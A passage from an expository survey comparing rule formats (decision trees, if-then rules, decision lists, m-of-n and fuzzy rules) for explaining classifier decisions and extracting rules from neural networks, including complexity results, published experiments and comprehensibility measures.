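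Explanations are harder to read from a rule when its features have unequal weights. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) uses the oblique rule "if 2x₁ − x₂ is greater than 1, then yes", where both features can be 0, 1 or 2. If x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 0, the value of x₁ is a sufficient reason for "yes". If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the answer is also "yes", but the reason has to include both values.

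### Superfluous tests in a tree

The path that an input follows through a tree is always enough for the decision, because every input that passes the same tests reaches the same leaf. But it may contain tests that make no difference. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, adapt this published tree, which predicts whether a user reads or skips an online post:

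```
long post?
├─ yes → SKIPS
└─ no  → new thread?
         ├─ yes → READS
         └─ no  → known author?
                  ├─ yes → READS
                  └─ no  → SKIPS
```

A short follow-up post by a known author passes through three tests. The user would also read a short post by a known author in a new thread, so the thread test is unnecessary here. The sufficient reason is "short post, known author".

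Izza and colleagues find such reasons by comparing the input's path with every path to another class:

1. For each of those other paths, list the features on which it conflicts with the input's path. Here, the path for long posts conflicts on length, and the path for follow-ups by unknown authors conflicts on author.
2. Start with all the features on the input's path and try removing them one at a time. A removal is allowed if at least one feature from every list remains.

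The procedure takes polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. It finds a reason from which no feature can be removed, but another reason might have fewer features. Finding the smallest reason is NP-hard even for a tree.

A path can also omit a reason. The path for a long follow-up post by an unknown author contains only the length test, but "follow-up, unknown author" is a second sufficient reason for skipping it. The user would still skip a shorter version unless it also started a new thread or came from a known author, but someone who saw only the path would expect the user to read it.

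To find the contrastive explanations, we compare the input with every path to another class and list the features on which they conflict. Each path gives at most one contrastive explanation, so a tree with 50 leaves can't produce more than 49 for any decision. The number of sufficient reasons, however, can grow exponentially.

For numerical features, a reason is more useful when it states the tests on the path instead of the input's exact values. One of the trees in the paper predicts that a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes will reoffend. The path includes a test for juvenile crimes, but this test is superfluous. "Two prior offences and age 25 or under" is enough for the prediction, and it is more informative than "two prior offences and age 20".

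For some functions, every decision tree has a path with superfluous tests. Suppose a bank refuses any application that fails at least one of ten checks. Whatever order the tree uses, an application that fails only the last check in that order follows a path with all ten tests, although that failure alone is a sufficient reason for the refusal. Izza and colleagues prove this for any number of checks.

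They also looked for superfluous tests in trees learned from data. They used a commercial tool designed to learn interpretable trees and limited it to six tests per path. For 27 of the 30 data sets they report, the tree had at least one path with a superfluous feature. On the median data set, about a third of the paths had one. In those paths, between 17% and 45% of the features were superfluous on average, depending on the data set. Trees optimised for small size also had superfluous features. In examples from earlier papers, 55% to 75% of the paths contained them. One path in a tic-tac-toe tree has five tests, but an X in both the top-right and bottom-right corners is enough to determine the class.

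The results of Izza and colleagues support the claim that a path through a tree needs pruning before anyone presents it as a reason, but not their broader conclusion that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. Pruning took negligible time in their experiments, and every decision by a tree of depth six still has a reason with at most six conditions.

### Positive and negative decisions in a rule set

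In a set of if-then rules for one class, any satisfied rule explains a positive decision, while a negative one takes a failed condition from every rule. The four rules for chronic kidney disease show how to find both kinds of explanation for a negative diagnosis. Suppose a patient has albumin of 0, normal red blood cells, no diabetes, haemoglobin of 13, packed cell volume of 40, normal pus cells, blood pressure of 70 and sodium of 140. The failed conditions are:

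- albumin, in the rule that requires albumin other than 0
- red blood cells, in the three-condition rule that requires them to be abnormal
- diabetes, in the diabetes rule
- red blood cells and packed cell volume, in the five-condition rule

The sufficient reason is albumin, red blood cells and diabetes, the only minimal set with a feature from each line. The contrastive explanations come from the same list, because changing all the failed conditions in one rule makes it apply. Changing any one of albumin, red blood cells or diabetes is enough to make the diagnosis positive. The pair in the last line is not minimal, since it contains red blood cells.

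A computer can do this quickly for any number of rules. Positive decisions are harder, even though the satisfied rule seems to supply the reason. That rule may contain superfluous conditions, like the flower condition in the four-rule version of the hollyhock classifier. To show that a condition is superfluous, we have to check that the other rules cover every input that the shortened rule would add. Contrastive explanations are also difficult, because changing a feature may stop one rule from applying but make another apply, so the search has to consider all the rules together.

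In a decision list, the rule that applies may be only one of several reasons. The following list has the same structure as an example from Ignatiev and Marques-Silva:

- If unemployed and in debt, refuse.
- Otherwise, if there is a guarantor, grant.
- Otherwise, refuse.

The first rule refuses an unemployed applicant who is in debt and has no guarantor. "Unemployed and in debt" is a sufficient reason for the refusal. "No guarantor" is another, because the only rule that grants loans requires a guarantor. To get the loan, the applicant needs a guarantor and must either find a job or pay off the debt. The first rule on its own doesn't mention the guarantor.

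*Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) compares the size of explanations from unordered rule sets and decision lists. Rule sets gave smaller explanations when the rules had to fit the training data perfectly, but decision lists gave smaller ones when the learning algorithm could trade some accuracy for a smaller model.

### Decisions shared by several fuzzy rules

A fuzzy rule can hold to a high degree without determining the class. In the earlier example, one rule for "positive" holds to degree 0.5 and two rules for "negative" hold to degree 0.3 each. The weighted average is 0.45, so the answer is "negative". If either negative rule stopped applying, the average would rise to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the answer would be "positive". Neither negative rule is enough by itself, so a sufficient reason has to fix enough features to keep both of them strong relative to the positive rule.

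When a fuzzy classifier follows its strongest rule, it is clear which rule decided the outcome, but the reason for the decision still depends on the other rules. For example, the rules "if both features are high, then positive" and "if both are low, then negative" together give "positive" when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1. At (0.9, 0.2), neither feature is enough alone, since setting the other to 0 reverses the decision. The only sufficient reason is therefore "x₁ is 0.9 and x₂ is 0.2", which applies to a single point.

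A more useful reason would give ranges, as a box rule does. For example, the answer is always positive when x₁ is at least 0.85 and x₂ is at least 0.16, and also when x₁ is at least 0.89 and x₂ is at least 0.12. The fuzzy rules contain neither of these conditions. To work them out, the reader needs the membership functions, the definition of "and" and all the competing rules.

### Nine questions and their worst cases

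Audemard and colleagues compare classifiers by nine questions a user might ask. Some concern a single decision and others a whole class. The table gives the answers for the hollyhock classifier when the input is a plant with all four features.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which input gets the same class with the fewest of this input's features present? | A plant with only deciduous foliage and heart-shaped leaves |
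| What is one sufficient reason? | Deciduous foliage and heart-shaped leaves |
| Which are the closest inputs with the other class? | The same plant without deciduous foliage |
| How many inputs get a given class? | 11 of the 16 are not hollyhocks |
| Which inputs are they? | One is the plant without deciduous foliage but with the other three features |
| Must every input in the class have a given feature, or lack it? | Every hollyhock has deciduous foliage |
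| Is a given feature irrelevant to the class? | None of the four is irrelevant |
| Does an input in the class always stay there when it gains a given feature? | Yes, for all four features |
| On how many features can this input differ from another member of its class? | At most 2 |

For decision trees, an algorithm can answer all nine questions in polynomial time. Where the answer is a list that may be exponentially long, this means polynomial time for each item. For DNFs and decision lists, no algorithm can answer any of the nine in polynomial time for every input and both classes, unless P = NP. The same is true of random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.

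Counting the inputs assigned to a class is easier with a tree than with if-then rules. With n yes/no features, a leaf reached after d tests covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and leaves don't overlap, so we can add up the leaves for a class. The three if-then rules for the fever, cough and fatigue diagnosis each cover two combinations of symptoms, but together they cover four rather than six, because the combination with all three symptoms satisfies every rule. With many overlapping rules, correcting for inputs counted more than once can take exponential time.

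The hardness proof for sufficient reasons uses the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any combination of values meets a list of requirements, such as "a or b" and "not a or c". It turns the list into a set of rules:

1. For each requirement, write a rule that assigns "yes" when the input violates it. For "a or b", the rule is "if not a and not b, then yes". An input now gets "no" only if it meets all the requirements.
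2. Add an extra feature z and the rule "if every feature is present, including z, then yes".
3. Ask for a sufficient reason for the "yes" given to the input with every feature present.

If the requirements have no solution, every input gets "yes", so no feature has to stay fixed and the only sufficient reason is the empty set. If they have a solution, that solution with z absent gets "no", so the empty set can't be a sufficient reason. A fast method for finding sufficient reasons would therefore also show whether the requirements have a solution, and no known algorithm does that quickly in every case.

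The rule that an input satisfies can include conditions that don't affect the decision. Suppose four rules assign "yes" to "a and b", "a and not b", "not a and b" and "not a and not b". An input with a and b satisfies the first rule, but that rule is not a sufficient reason in the strict sense, because every input gets "yes" whether or not a or b holds.

The hardness result for rule sets applies only when the questions cover both classes. A one-class rule set makes it quick to find the reasons for negative decisions and the changes that would make them positive. Decision lists are harder to analyze. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that even deciding whether any input gets a given class is NP-complete for a list.

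Polynomial time also means polynomial in the size of the tree, which may be far larger than an equivalent rule set, as it is for policies with many separate pairs of symptoms. Searching the tree efficiently helps little if the tree is too large to build.

The comparison does not cover m-of-n or fuzzy rules. A single m-of-n rule on separate features is easy to analyse by counting. Sets of m-of-n rules and fuzzy rule sets with a default class both include sets of if-then rules as a special case, so their worst cases are at least as hard to analyse.

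### Explaining decision lists with a solver

Audemard and colleagues point out that experiments are needed to show how hard these questions are in practice. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva provide one for sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations. They use a satisfiability solver to look for an input that keeps certain feature values fixed but gets a different class from the decision list. If there is none, those values are enough for the decision. The method then removes features one at a time until it reaches a minimal set.

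The researchers divided each of 72 data sets into training and test data in five ways and learned a decision list from each training set. This gave 360 lists of 6 to 2,055 rules each. The largest logical formula had nearly four million clauses. For all 360 lists, the solver found every sufficient reason and every contrastive explanation for every example in the data set within the limit of half an hour per list on a laptop.

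Most decisions had only one sufficient reason but many contrastive explanations. Contrastive explanations were also shorter, averaging at most 2.8 features on any data set, while sufficient reasons averaged between 1 and 15.8 features, depending on the data set. An explanation that a solver finds quickly can therefore still be too long for most readers.

This is good evidence that the worst case rarely matters for decision lists learned from ordinary data. But the lists came from a standard rule learner, not a trained network, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would perform on extracted rules with more complicated overlaps.

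### Short reasons without a shallow tree

A reason that can be computed may still be long. Cooper and colleagues call a classifier interpretable if every decision has a sufficient reason with at most k conditions, for some small number k. They prove that this holds exactly when both the "yes" class and the "no" class can be written as k-DNFs, which are sets of rules with at most k conditions each.

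If both classes have such rules, every input satisfies at least one of them, and that rule contains a sufficient reason. Conversely, if every decision has a reason with at most k conditions, we can turn each reason into a rule and collect the rules for each class.

Short sufficient reasons also guarantee short contrastive explanations. If every input has a sufficient reason with at most k conditions, a decision can be reversed by copying the values in such a reason from any input of the other class, which changes at most k values. Short contrastive explanations don't guarantee short sufficient reasons. In a parity function, changing any one condition reverses the decision, but every sufficient reason contains all the conditions.

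A tree of depth k meets the definition, because its paths give rules with at most k conditions for both classes. Some classifiers without a shallow tree also meet it. For "at least 5 of 9", any five true conditions are enough for "yes" and any five false ones for "no", yet every tree for this function has a path with nine tests. A tree's depth can therefore be much greater than the number of conditions needed to explain one decision.

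If a class has k rules with k conditions each, the k conditions of one satisfied rule are enough to explain a positive decision, and one failed condition from each rule is enough to explain a negative one. Either explanation therefore needs at most k conditions, but a decision tree for the same function may need paths with k² tests. For three rules with three conditions each, an explanation needs at most three conditions, while the tree may need a path with nine tests.

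Cooper and colleagues use this idea to design a new format, the nested k-DNF. It arranges conditions in a grid with k rows and k columns. Each rule can take conditions from any of the rows, but within a row it has to start at the left and can't skip any conditions. A rule can contain at most k conditions in total.

Suppose k is 2, the first row contains fever and cough, and the second contains rash and headache. The permitted rules include "fever and cough", "rash and headache" and "fever and rash". A patient with only a cough and a headache satisfies none of them. To explain the negative decision, we take the first failed condition in each row, which gives "no fever and no rash". This method explains every negative decision, because a rule that contains any failed condition in a row must also contain the first one. There are k rows, so a negative decision never needs a reason with more than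 k conditions.

Nested k-DNFs can't express every classifier that has short reasons for its decisions. Majority functions such as "at least 5 of 9" have short reasons but are not nested k-DNFs when k is 3 or more. Cooper and colleagues prove that nested k-DNFs can express more functions than trees of depth k if the number of features is within a certain range. No number of features qualifies until k reaches 7, where the range is 49 to 282, so the proof doesn't apply to the smaller values of k in their experiments.

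Those experiments compared nested k-DNFs with trees of depth k from CART, a standard tree learner, on 11 data sets. The nested rules can describe either the "yes" class or the "no" class, so the researchers tried both. Averaging the printed test accuracies over the data sets gives:

| k | Trees | Nested rules for "yes" | Nested rules for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3% | 79.4% | 79.0% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 81.6% | 81.5% |
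| 4 | 84.5% | 82.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 85.9% | 82.3% | 83.5% |
| 6 | 87.1% | 82.8% | 84.0% |

Cooper and colleagues describe the two formats as comparable, which fits the results for k = 2 and k = 3. With longer reasons, the trees do better. On tic-tac-toe, trees rose from 72.4% at k = 3 to 92.3% at k = 6, while nested rules never got above 80.2%. On the Pima diabetes data, however, nested rules for "yes" beat the trees at every k, by one to two percentage points.

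The nested models usually had fewer than half as many rules as the trees had leaves, partly because the rules describe only one class, whereas the leaves cover both. The simple learning method chose conditions and rules one at a time, and its results varied between runs, so the lower accuracy at large k may come from the algorithm as well as the format.

### Reasons for the rules and reasons for the model

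All the guarantees in this comparison apply to the rules themselves. When the rules imitate another model, a sufficient reason for the rules' decision may not be sufficient for the model's decision. Suppose the rule extracted from the fever, cough and fatigue model is "if fever, then diagnosis". For a patient with a fever and a cough, the rule and the model both give the diagnosis. Fever alone is a sufficient reason under the rule but not under the model, which would not diagnose a patient with only a fever.

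Contrastive explanations can fail in the same way. For a patient with all three symptoms, the extracted rule implies that removing the fever would reverse the diagnosis, but the model would still return the same diagnosis because of the cough and fatigue.

High fidelity reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the rules and the model give different outputs on 5% of inputs, and a sufficient reason covers 10% of inputs. If all the differences fall within that 10%, the reason is wrong for half the inputs it covers. In the five-test tree that approximated "at least 5 of 9", the path "A and B" is a sufficient reason for "yes". The model outputs "yes" for only 99 of the 128 inputs that follow this path, or 77%, because it also requires at least three of the other seven conditions.

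We can test a reason on the model by fixing the features it contains, varying the others and recording the predicted classes. If any input gets a different class, the reason is false for the model. As with any rule checked by sampling, agreement on every sampled input doesn't prove the reason true.

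## Can any of these formats describe a deep network?

A deep network passes its input through several layers of hidden units before it outputs a class. Rules can describe which class the network gives to which inputs, or what makes each hidden unit active. Rules for the whole network use input features as conditions, so "if fever and cough, then diagnosis" can describe a network whether it has one layer or 50. Rules for a hidden unit use the activity of other units as conditions, as in "unit 57 is active if at least 3 of units 4, 9, 12 and 30 are active".

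A rule format determines how conditions combine, but the conditions must also mean something to the reader. Those drawn from a patient's record already do, because the record's features have names. In a photograph the features are pixels, and a reader learns almost nothing from "pixel 312 is bright", even when the rule containing it is correct. Hidden units don't have names. Towell and Shavlik's MofN algorithm avoided this problem because its small networks started from experts' rules, and it could reuse the names in those rules. The exact translations of networks into fuzzy rules don't solve it.

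A hidden unit may not have a single meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many units. One unit then responds to a mixture of unrelated things. If unit 30 responds to both dogs and car wheels, a rule that contains "unit 30 is active" may have perfect fidelity, but the reader won't know which one the network has detected.

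### M-of-n rules for each layer

Many researchers had concluded from this kind of spreading that rules could not explain the hidden units of large networks. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, which they first presented in 2019, tested that claim with m-of-n rules. Their algorithm explains one unit at a time in terms of the layer before it:

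1. Turn the unit's activation, which is a number, into a yes-or-no condition. The algorithm chooses the cut-off with the highest information gain about the network's final classes.
2. Choose a cut-off for each incoming unit in the same way, but by its information gain about the condition from step 1. If the connecting weight is negative, use the opposite condition.
3. Sort the incoming conditions by the size of their weights. Form rules from the heaviest condition, the two heaviest, the three heaviest and so on, with every possible m.
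4. Return the rule with the lowest value of error + β × complexity.

The error is the share of examples on which the rule and the unit disagree. To measure complexity, Odense and d'Avila Garcez write the m-of-n rule out as if-then rules, count the conditions, take the logarithm and divide by the largest value possible for that number of inputs. The result ranges from 0 to 1, and β sets the weight given to complexity.

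One example is a unit in a network that classifies pictures of clothes. The unit has 25 inputs, one for each pixel in a 5 × 5 patch. Sorting them by weight leaves 327 candidate rules, whereas trying every subset would mean more than 400 million. The algorithm found a 5-of-13 rule with an error of 2.5%, a 3-of-4 rule with 4.3% and a single-condition rule with 13%. (The paper prints these as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but they are almost certainly fractions, because it also gives an error of 0.013% for an output layer whose accuracy is 98.7% in a table.) The complexities work out at 0.49, 0.14 and 0. The 5-of-13 rule is the best of the three when β is below about 0.05, the 3-of-4 rule is best from there up to about 0.63, and the single-condition rule is best above that.

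The main experiment used three networks that classify handwritten digits. All three had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, then a layer of 128 units and an output layer with one unit per digit. Two were trained on the digit labels with all layers learning together, one with ReLU units in its convolutional layers and the other with tanh units. The third network's first three layers were trained as an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and its output layer was trained separately afterwards. The algorithm took each layer's inputs from the network itself, so errors in one layer's rules did not carry over to the next.

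| Layer | Networks trained end to end | Network trained as an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | Similar lowest errors for ReLU and tanh, but simpler rules for tanh | Lower errors than ReLU in the second layer at every complexity |
| 128-unit layer | Much worse than the convolutional layers | Better than in the other two networks |
| Output layer | Compact rules with an average error of about 1.3% | No accurate rules at any complexity |

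The paper's abstract counts autoencoders among the networks whose output layer is easy to explain, which contradicts these results.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez confirmed the good results for output layers on two more networks trained end to end. With β at 0.1, the rules agreed with the output units 98.8% of the time for clothes and 99.9% for faces. For comparison, a unit that stands for one of ten digits should be inactive for about 90% of images, so a rule that it is never active would have a fidelity of about 90%. The digit rules still do much better, with an error of 1.3% instead of 10%.

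Some of the rules are also longer than their complexity scores suggest. The digit and clothes rules both score 0.06 on average. The output units of the digit network have 128 inputs, so this score is about that of a 4-of-8 rule. The clothes network has 1,024 units in the layer before the output, and a rule with the same score must list more than 50 of them. Even the short rules refer only to hidden units, so Odense and d'Avila Garcez propose explaining those units by other methods.

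Odense and d'Avila Garcez also altered 1,000 digit images to make the network misclassify them. When m-of-n rules replaced the output layer, 376 of the images got the correct class. They suggest that the rules may be more robust than the network. But the result also means that the rules and the network disagreed on at least 37.6% of these images, although the rules for the digits matched the output units at least 98.7% of the time on ordinary images.

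### Format, search or network?

The output layer trained on the autoencoder's features can be described exactly with one rule per digit. The layer chooses the digit with the largest weighted sum of the 128 activations, so it predicts 3 when the sum for 3 exceeds each of the other nine. The rule for 3 therefore has nine oblique conditions. The m-of-n rules failed because they use less information. They only count how many units pass a cut-off, which ignores how strongly each unit is active and how much weight it has.

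In *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025) show how unequal weights cause errors in rule extraction even when every input is yes or no. One of their units has five conditions, two with a weight of 6 and three with a weight of 2. It is active when both weight-6 conditions and at least two of the weight-2 conditions hold. The usual way of turning such a unit into a rule treats all the weights it keeps as equal, and the best rule it can produce requires all five conditions. This rule agrees with the unit on 29 of the 32 possible inputs but misses three of the four on which the unit is active. Three if-then rules with four conditions each would match the unit exactly. A single rule that requires both weight-6 conditions and "at least 2 of" the three weight-2 conditions would also match it, but the algorithm of Odense and d'Avila Garcez doesn't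 search for rules of this combined form.

The format can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of rule worked on the output layers of the other two digit networks, which had the same number of units but different training. Training a hidden layer to classify digits encourages it to separate them clearly, so a few units may be enough to identify each one. An autoencoder is trained to preserve the whole image, which could leave the evidence for each digit spread over many units. This explanation is plausible, but Odense and d'Avila Garcez left the question for later work.

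The search may have contributed too. Sorting inputs by weight finds the best m-of-n rule if every combination of input values can occur. In images, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so if two neighbours both have large weights, the second may add almost no information. The best rule might replace it with an input that has a smaller weight, but the algorithm never tries that rule.

On small networks, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their search for m-of-n rules with CORELS, a program that finds optimal lists of if-then rules within set limits. At similar complexity, the m-of-n rules were up to about three percentage points less accurate. CORELS ran out of memory on a network with 25 hidden units, so nobody knows how far from optimal the rules for the digit networks are. Their results are evidence only against m-of-n rules found by one heuristic, though they suggest more broadly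 that rule extraction may be impossible as a general method for explaining the inside of a network.

### Rules for features in language models

Sparse autoencoder features make better rule conditions than single units because each feature is meant to respond to one kind of text. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

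In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues extracted such rules from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Attention heads in transformers like GPT-2 bring information from earlier words to the current one. The basic rule for a head's output feature has two conditions, one on an earlier word and one on the current word. For example, one feature becomes active when "If" appears earlier and the current word is "then". A feature counts as active when any of its rules applies, so its description is a DNF.

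To find the rules for an output feature, the algorithm picks the 100 input features that promote it most when they occur on an earlier word. For each of these input features, it picks the 100 features of the current word that direct the most attention to that input feature. It then ranks the resulting 10,000 candidate rules, each a pair of features, by their weights or by their effect on a small set of training texts.

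Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and report that around 100 rules per feature describe a majority of them well. At that rate, the sample alone would take about 1.4 million rules. The fit was generally worse in higher layers, and features there needed more rules. The test was also fairly easy because it left out all the texts in which a feature was only weakly active. For each feature, it used the 100 texts with the highest activation and 100 texts with an activation of zero, half of them for evaluation.

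Two-condition rules also miss some of what the heads do:

- Absence rules: one feature becomes active at the end of web addresses, but the word "twitter" earlier in the text draws attention away and suppresses it. An exact rule would need the extra condition "and no 'twitter'". Friedman and colleagues added such distracting words to texts and found that each further copy reduced the activation more, so the effect is a matter of degree.
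- Counting rules: another feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. This resembles an m-of-n rule whose conditions are "word 1 is 'games'", "word 2 is 'games'" and so on.

Both kinds occur even in the first layer. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how common absence rules are, from over a quarter of features to most of them. Friedman and colleagues point out that researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, which rarely reveals either kind.

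The rules cover only attention heads, so the feed-forward layers between them need a separate description. In higher layers, the conditions are themselves features that someone has to interpret and may mislabel. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that are more active in reasoning than in other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features became active when they inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning. A rule that begins "if the model is reasoning" might therefore mean "if these words appear", even if it predicts the next feature perfectly.

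Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, write logic rules for a network's decision using conditions built from the activations in any one chosen layer, so they don't have to work through every layer. They applied this method to a transformer that judges whether a text is positive or negative. This single classification task is far easier to describe than everything a language model does.

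### Rules for input-output behaviour

Rules written in terms of the input features don't need names for hidden units. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) converts a ReLU network with categorical inputs, such as colour and size, into if-then rules that agree with the network on every input. The algorithm uses the hidden units to find the rules, but the rules themselves don't mention them.

For each ReLU unit, the algorithm lists rules for when the unit is off and outputs 0, and for when it is on, with a formula for its weighted sum. It then combines these lists layer by layer. In Lal and Mithal's example, a network with two hidden units classifies tomatoes as ripe or not. Both units output 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big and 0 for any other. The network classifies a tomato as ripe when the two outputs add up to at least 1, so the final rules are "if red and medium, then ripe" and "if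 red and big, then ripe".

Lal and Mithal tested networks with only nine hidden units on four data sets with six to nine features. They compared the exact list with a shorter list of only the rules that apply to at least one training example, and with a tree trained on the network's answers. They call the tree TREPAN, but it doesn't generate extra inputs. The last two columns give fidelity on the test examples that the network got wrong.

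| Data set | Rules, exact list | Rules, short list | Fidelity, short list | Fidelity on errors, short list | Fidelity on errors, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 90.4% |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% | 87.5% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% | 38.5% |

For adult income, the exact list is about seven times as long as a list of every distinct positive example in the training data. This is partly because the algorithm always tests the features in a fixed order, which splits some rules into several narrower ones, so a shorter exact list may exist.

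The nursery and cars results don't support Lal and Mithal's conclusion that users can safely prune the lists. Removing 38 of the 280 nursery rules hardly affects overall fidelity, but the remaining rules reproduce only about half of the network's mistakes. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 32 mistakes for nursery and 13 for cars, so these estimates are rough. Still, someone who wants rules in order to find a network's errors may lose the rules that reproduce them.

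*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) searches for short approximate rules instead. The method starts with a population of 100 rule sets, then recombines and alters the best ones over 200 generations. It scores each rule set by how often it agrees with the network and, in one version, by how few conditions it has. Several rules can apply to the same input, and each adds its own weight to the class it supports, so a single rule is not always enough for a decision.

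The networks had 48 hidden units and predicted breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes from tables of patient data. Kodavanti and colleagues trained each network on patients whose values lay in the middle of the distribution and kept patients with extreme values for a separate test. The preference for short rule sets reduced the average rule set from between 39 and 197 conditions to between 1.5 and 14, and accuracy often improved slightly.

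Although the search maximises fidelity, the published results give only accuracy. With two classes, we can work out the range in which fidelity must lie. The rules and the network disagree at least as often as their accuracies differ, and at most as often as their error rates added together. For the short rule sets and networks trained on the middle 80% of patients, this gives:

| Task and patients | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Possible fidelity |
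|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, typical | 100% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Breast cancer, extreme | 75.9% | 92.5% | 68.4–83.4% |
| Heart disease, typical | 88.8% | 89.3% | 78.1–99.5% |
| Heart disease, extreme | 77.7% | 84.8% | 62.5–92.9% |
| Diabetes, typical | 74.9% | 72.4% | 47.3–97.5% |
| Diabetes, extreme | 69.2% | 69.8% | 39.0–99.4% |

Kodavanti and colleagues emphasise that the rules are often more accurate than the network on extreme patients, but this makes the rules a worse explanation of the network. For breast cancer, the rules disagree with the network on at least one extreme patient in six, and someone reading the rules would not learn that the network does badly on these patients.

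In another experiment, the method learned from random inputs classified by the network, without access to the original data. The rules' accuracy on typical heart patients fell from 90.0% to 83.5%. Kodavanti and colleagues think that the network is inaccurate where it had little training data, and that the rules copied its behaviour there. If so, the less accurate rules could be more faithful to the network, but confirming this would require measuring their fidelity.

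### Checking a rule on every input

A rule that agrees with the network on every test example may still fail on other inputs. Wurm shows that checking whether a rule holds for every input is co-NP-complete for box, oblique and m-of-n rules, and also for monotonicity rules, his way of making fuzzy rules precise enough to check. He interprets "if income is high and debt is low, then the score is high" to mean that raising income and lowering debt never lowers the score. This interpretation leaves out the membership functions, so checking it doesn't verify the degrees that a fuzzy rule assigns. Because a monotonicity rule compares two applicants, Wurm places two copies of the network side by side, gives each copy one applicant, and writes the comparison as an ordinary rule for the combined network.

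It is much easier to confirm that a rule is false if we are told which ReLU units are on and which of the rule's conditions hold. The remaining calculation is then linear, and a standard method quickly finds a counterexample or shows that there is none in that case. The problem is hard because there can be so many cases. The nine hidden units in the NN2Rules experiments have at most 512 combinations of on and off. The 48 units in the NeuroRule networks have up to 281 trillion, although many of these can't occur. Wurm obtains the same result for networks whose units output only 0 or 1, so the difficulty doesn't depend on inputs being continuous.

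These results concern rules that must hold for every possible input. Estimating a rule's fidelity is a different problem, and it doesn't get harder as the network gets deeper. If a rule holds for 1,000 randomly chosen patients to whom it applies, we can be 95% confident that it fails for fewer than about 0.3% of such patients. But if it fails for only one combination of 20 yes-or-no features, and all combinations are equally common, a sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of including a counterexample. The estimate also applies only to patients from the same population, so it is weak evidence about unusual patients or inputs that someone has altered to fool the network.

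## Which formats do people understand best?

Testing whether people understand extracted rules requires experiments with people, so most researchers count rules or conditions instead. Craven and Shavlik admit that a tree's comprehensibility is "problematic to measure" and use its size as a substitute, though the measured size depends on how they count.

The size of the rule "at least 5 of 9" depends on how it is counted. Craven and Shavlik count an m-of-n test as n symbols because it lists n conditions, so the rule has a size of 9. Odense and d'Avila Garcez count the conditions in the equivalent DNF, which has 126 rules with five conditions each, so the size is 630. No other m-of-n rule on nine inputs has a larger DNF, so the rule gets the maximum complexity of 1 on their scale from 0 to 1.

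| Measure | Written as one m-of-n rule | Written as if-then rules |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 1 | 126 |
| Conditions listed | 9 | 630 |
| Conditions in the equivalent DNF | 630 | 630 |

Counting the listed conditions favours m-of-n rules because it ignores the effort of counting how many hold. "All 9" and "at least 5 of 9" both have a size of 9, although one failed condition rules out "all 9" and it takes five to rule out "at least 5 of 9". Counting the conditions in the DNF is biased against m-of-n rules because it treats every reader as having to write out all 126 combinations of five conditions. By this count, "at least 5 of 9" is 70 times as large as "all 9".

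The number of m-of-n tests or fuzzy rules also doesn't measure everything a reader has to understand. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) quotes Michael Pazzani's complaint from 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models easier to understand.

### What counts as understanding?

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish three properties that researchers often combine under "interpretability":

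- A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases.
- It is more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints that come from the user's existing knowledge.
- It is more plausible if a user is more likely to accept it.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. In one of their examples, the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days. Anyone could apply this model correctly, but nobody would believe it.

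For extracted rules, there is a further complication. A person who applies the rules perfectly still predicts the model's output only as often as the rules agree with the model. Suppose there are two classes, the rules have a fidelity of 90%, and a reader applies them correctly 97.6% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the reader predicts the model's output in

0.976 × 0.9 + 0.024 × 0.1 = 88%

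of cases. (The second term covers cases where the reader's mistake happens to cancel out an error in the rules.) Most of the wrong predictions come from the rules.

A format that is easier to read can therefore still be the worse choice. The five-test tree for "at least 5 of 9" had a fidelity of 71.5%, while the m-of-n rule is exact. People who never misread the tree would still make wrong predictions in 28.5% of cases, so the m-of-n rule would be worse only if they misapplied it more often than that.

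### Tables, trees and rules

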